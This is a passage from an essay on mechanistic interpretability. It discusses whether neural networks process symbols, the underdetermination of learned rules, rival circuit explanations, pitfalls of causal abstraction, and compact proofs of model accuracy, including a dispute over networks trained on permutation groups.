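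Yang and colleagues compare networks with people, who also reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. If sensitivity to content rules out symbol processing in networks, it seems to rule it out in people too. A classical theorist can answer that people know the rule but sometimes apply it badly because their memory and attention are limited. One could defend networks in a similar way, because McCoy and colleagues present evidence that something obscures the symbolic structure in GPT-OSS's vectors.

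Yang and colleagues think each side was partly right. The models started with no obvious symbol-processing machinery, which counts against the view that such machinery must be innate. But they acquired the ability by developing a form of symbol processing, which fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that the ability requires it.

Experiments could help resolve part of the remaining disagreement. Researchers could remove the leftover information about particular words from the heads' outputs and see whether the model's answers change. If the answers stayed the same, the model would be using an abstract variable, even though its activations also carried other information. If the answers changed for some words but not others, a rule with an ordinary variable would leave out part of what the model does.

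## What the evidence cannot establish

Even if a model passed that test, it would have passed only for the words the researchers tried, and any finite set of results fits more than one rule. In 1982, Saul Kripke illustrated this problem with an invented operation called "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers, such as 62 for 27 + 35, are correct for both plus and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, they should say 125 if they meant plus all along, and 5 if they meant quus. They may object that they learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in a similar way.

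Training data leave a network's rule equally undetermined. The clock-arithmetic network did not see about 8,900 of the possible problems in training. Each of these has 113 possible answers, so 113 to the power of about 8,900 different rules fit the training data perfectly.

Access to the weights helps a great deal. An investigator can run the network on 68 + 57, and can run the clock-arithmetic network on every possible problem. When there are too many inputs to test, the investigator can look for the mechanism. A network that computes quus needs a part that detects whether a number has reached 57. If the parts that add process 56 and 57 the same way, and nothing else overrides them, the investigator can reject quus as a description of the network without testing large numbers.

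We can't tell from a network's weights which of its outputs are mistakes. When GPT-J gets sums wrong, we could describe it as adding badly or as correctly following some other rule that gives those answers. Kripke argued that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended, but nobody designed GPT-J's weights. The claim about use doesn't need a standard of correctness, because it concerns the steps that produce the network's answers, including the wrong ones. Measurements inside a network may also fit more than one account, which is a more serious problem for that claim.

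### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate results.

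They searched in two directions. First, they listed every circuit that still computed XOR with the rest of the network deleted, and every consistent way of reading each circuit's units as logical operations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate results under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network.

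The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. These figures are undercounts because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits.

The counts make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But a network may contain two redundant routes to the answer. Deleting either one then leaves a perfect circuit, and both circuits are real. XOR also has only four input combinations, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. When the researchers trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations.

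The problem is unlikely to disappear in larger networks. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can also find different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it.

One response is to accept more than one explanation, since several may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. But this doesn't help with the claim about use when the rival explanations involve different steps. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter either, since it seems arbitrary to dismiss a rival for having one extra unit. Méloux and colleagues think it might help to require that an explanation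 also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. A circuit that works alone may not be what produces the answer when the whole network is running.

### Mappings that can fit anything

The stricter requirement comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping between them matches interventions on one to interventions on the other.

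Suppose the input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs contain matching symbols or neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the results. For A A B C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". If the algorithm's result for the first pair is replaced with the one from D E F G, where the first pair doesn't match, the answer becomes "yes", because neither pair now counts as matching. To test a network, researchers copy whatever they think represents the first pair's result from its run on D E F G into its run on A A B C. If the network also switches to "yes", it has behaved like the algorithm in that trial. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

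The intermediate result rarely has dedicated units, so researchers train a mapping to find it. The mapping converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, the experimenter swaps some of them, and the inverse mapping converts all the coordinates back into activations. The mapping is usually linear, meaning here that it only rotates or reflects the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

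Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. Their theorem covers any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, provided that the following conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
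- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Under these conditions, there is always a mapping that makes the network match the algorithm perfectly on interventions of this kind. Roughly, this is because each input produces a unique pattern of activations. A complicated enough mapping can identify the input from that pattern, compute what the algorithm would output, and select activations that make the network give the same answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. This is a more general version of the danger Kolen had warned about, that an observer can impose states on a recurrent network.

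The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model has to finish "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this to Pythia language models with random weights, and interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, so by this measure the untrained models were using the algorithm.

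Restricting the mapping to linear functions removed most of this effect. For a model with 410 million weights, linear mappings matched almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their success increased roughly with the model's ability. But a linear mapping sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so it may have learned some of the task itself.

Many researchers assume that networks represent features as directions in activation space, which would justify allowing only linear mappings, but a test that presupposes this can't also be evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues cite the helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark found as evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly. They still suspect that linear mappings are the right choice for the sentence about Juana and Kristi, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

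A better reason for using a linear mapping may be that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a linear mapping picks out information that the next layer can use in a single step. If a mapping needs eight layers to find a variable, as some in the experiments did, the rest of the network may be unable to find it. This doesn't show that every variable is linear, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses a more powerful mapping.

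Two checks don't depend on assuming linearity. Researchers can apply the same method to a network with random weights, where it should fail, and they can test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so it had not learned a general procedure for handling names. Some of the evidence for variables is less exposed to this problem. Yang and colleagues, for example, copied activations directly from one prompt to another, so no trained mapping could have produced their result.

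### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Most explanations describe a simplified version of a network. Researchers discard small components, group similar activations or round off attention, then check that the result behaves like the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a simplified model still agrees with the original on new kinds of input.

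In one study, researchers trained small transformers to predict the closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The trained models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The first layer seemed to compute the depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the bracket that needed closing.

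The researchers then simplified the second layer's queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much weight its attention head gives each position, by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most across a sample of the training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often erred on unfamiliar ones that the original got right. Anyone relying on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalized.

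In another simplification, the researchers made the head attend only to the position with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model closely matched the original except on deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better. It was closer to the algorithm a person would write, but it did not show the original network's weakness on those strings.

They found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head at a time, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The largest differences came when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to be an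 induction head, the mechanism behind the copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted.

These results suggest that the simplification kept coarse features and lost finer ones. For instance, it could preserve whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough for ordinary strings, but blur the exact depth. Using a wider range of inputs to choose what to keep might help. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for generalization while accounting for little of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps the largest variations may still discard it.

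The remedy is to test a simplified description where it is most likely to fail. Huang and colleagues, for example, included test strings longer than those in training. If a description passes such a test, there is some reason to trust it on longer strings, but not under every other kind of change.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest explanation

Finding the shortest description that matches a network on every input might avoid some of these problems, but no efficient general method for doing this is known, and there probably isn't one.

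A logical formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)" can easily be turned into a network that answers "yes" exactly when the formula is true, because units like the ReLU in the opening section can compute "and", "or" and "not" for inputs of 0 and 1. Finding out whether the network ever answers "yes" then means finding out whether any choice of A, B and C makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A method that solved it quickly for every formula could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

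Two results follow for networks whose inputs are 0 or 1:

- Deciding whether the rule "always answer no" matches a ReLU network on every input is coNP-complete, which means that it is as hard as showing that a formula can never be true.
- Finding the fewest input values that settle the network's answer in a given case, whatever the other inputs are, is at least as hard. If the network answers "no" in that case, the smallest number is zero exactly when it answers "no" to everything.

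The shortest conceivable rule is therefore already hard to confirm. With 100 inputs, trying every combination would take about 10³⁰ runs.

These results concern the worst case. They show that a method can't be fast for every possible network unless it is also fast for every formula, but gradient descent may produce networks that are much easier to analyse than ones built from difficult formulas. The results also don't rule out finding a good explanation by luck or insight, and they have little bearing on approximate descriptions. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate a rule's fidelity to within one percentage point, however many inputs the network has, although such a sample could miss rare cases where the network outputs "yes".

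Handwritten rule systems have the same problem, because people can write the same formulas as rules, so the difficulty is not evidence that networks lack rules. But practical methods take shortcuts because of it, which is another reason not to read much into a failed search for a short program. Researchers are still looking for guarantees within these limits. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

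### Turning an explanation into a proof

The most demanding test of an explanation so far is to use it to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed proving a minimum accuracy for a network over all possible inputs. They judge a proof by its length and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true one. Running the network on every input proves the exact accuracy but requires a lot of calculation, while a one-line proof can give the trivial guarantee that accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high accuracy with much less calculation than checking every input.

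Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the numbers are 5, 20, 21 and 10, the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest, so the answer 21 receives the highest score.

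To turn this into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed accuracy from a network's weights. For everything the explanation leaves out, the program assumes the values that would do most harm. Three of their 102 strategies show the trade-off:

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation; runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
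| The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This is strong evidence that the explanation captures something real, because the guarantee covers every input, which rules out a rule like quus or a simplification that fails on untested cases. The proof doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since a different one might support an equally short proof.

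A low guarantee is harder to interpret. The third proof loses some of its guarantee because the explanation is only approximately true of the networks. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers. But the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for bounding sums, it fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

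Small unexplained remainders are an even greater obstacle. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which differs slightly from its simplified description. In the real network these differences mostly don't accumulate, but nobody has a short explanation of why. The proof therefore has to allow for the worst possible combined error, which is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. If so, proofs of this kind will become harder to find as networks get deeper, even for explanations that are largely right.

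### A dispute about permutations

The method has already helped with a disagreement between researchers. A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them, and there are 120 of them. Applying one permutation and then another always has the same result as applying a single permutation. Several groups trained networks with one hidden layer to identify that single permutation from the other two, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible problems. Clock arithmetic is the same type of task, but it combines turns of the clock hand instead of reorderings.

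In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them with its ReLU units and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. In clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations, and the method is the one Nanda and colleagues had found earlier.

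In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, this formula explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and keeping only the part it explained reduced the error by 70%. They also found the matrices in the network's weights and activations, and removing the components that are essential under this account destroyed the network's performance.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) described a different algorithm for the same type of network on the same task. They found that most units divide the permutations into a few groups, called cosets, and respond almost identically to all the members of a group. One unit might give the first permutation a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its group, and do the same for the second. In their example, the two values add up to zero in five of the 25 combinations, and these are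 exactly the combinations in which the result sends item 1 to place 5, so any other sum rules out that placement. The network finds the answer by elimination, using many units that each rule out one item in one place.

This account is much closer to a list of rules than the matrix-based one. "If the values don't cancel, item 1 is not in place 5" has a condition and a conclusion that a person can understand. Stander and colleagues supported the account with interventions and believed they had completely reverse-engineered the networks. They also found it "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions", even on so simple a task.

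Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both groups had correctly described individual units but not how the units work together. They found that the matrices act on a small set of vectors by reordering them. In one case, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and each matrix reorders them just as its permutation reorders the five items. This explains both earlier observations, because the units are built from the matrices and respond identically to permutations that move a given vector to the same place.

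They then test the explanations. Their program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in the ideal network, and how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Where the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because any mismatch with the real weights only weakens the guarantee.

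Across 100 networks, the explanation based on cosets never guaranteed accuracy above 0%. Wu and colleagues didn't write a corresponding program for Chughtai and colleagues' account, which they criticise for not explaining how ReLU units multiply matrices. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every problem, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks.

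The 0% for cosets shows that the coset account is too incomplete to explain why the networks get the right answers, but it doesn't refute the account. Wu and colleagues confirm that the units do respond to cosets, and they concede that their program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about what the account leaves open.

Their check on the interventions is more worrying, because much of the evidence about networks comes from interventions. They repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and got results in the same direction. An intervention can therefore produce the result an explanation predicts even when that explanation is wrong. A successful prediction is stronger evidence when rival explanations predict a different result, as they did when Yang and colleagues' prompts set "wo" against "fe".

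Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their proofs guaranteed nothing and found that many worked differently from their account. In some, the units did not cover all the pairs of vectors that the account requires. In others, a quantity that should have been constant varied between units, and these networks also had larger weights and a higher error. All 100 networks had shown the properties that the two earlier groups described, so checking for those properties alone would not have revealed the difference.
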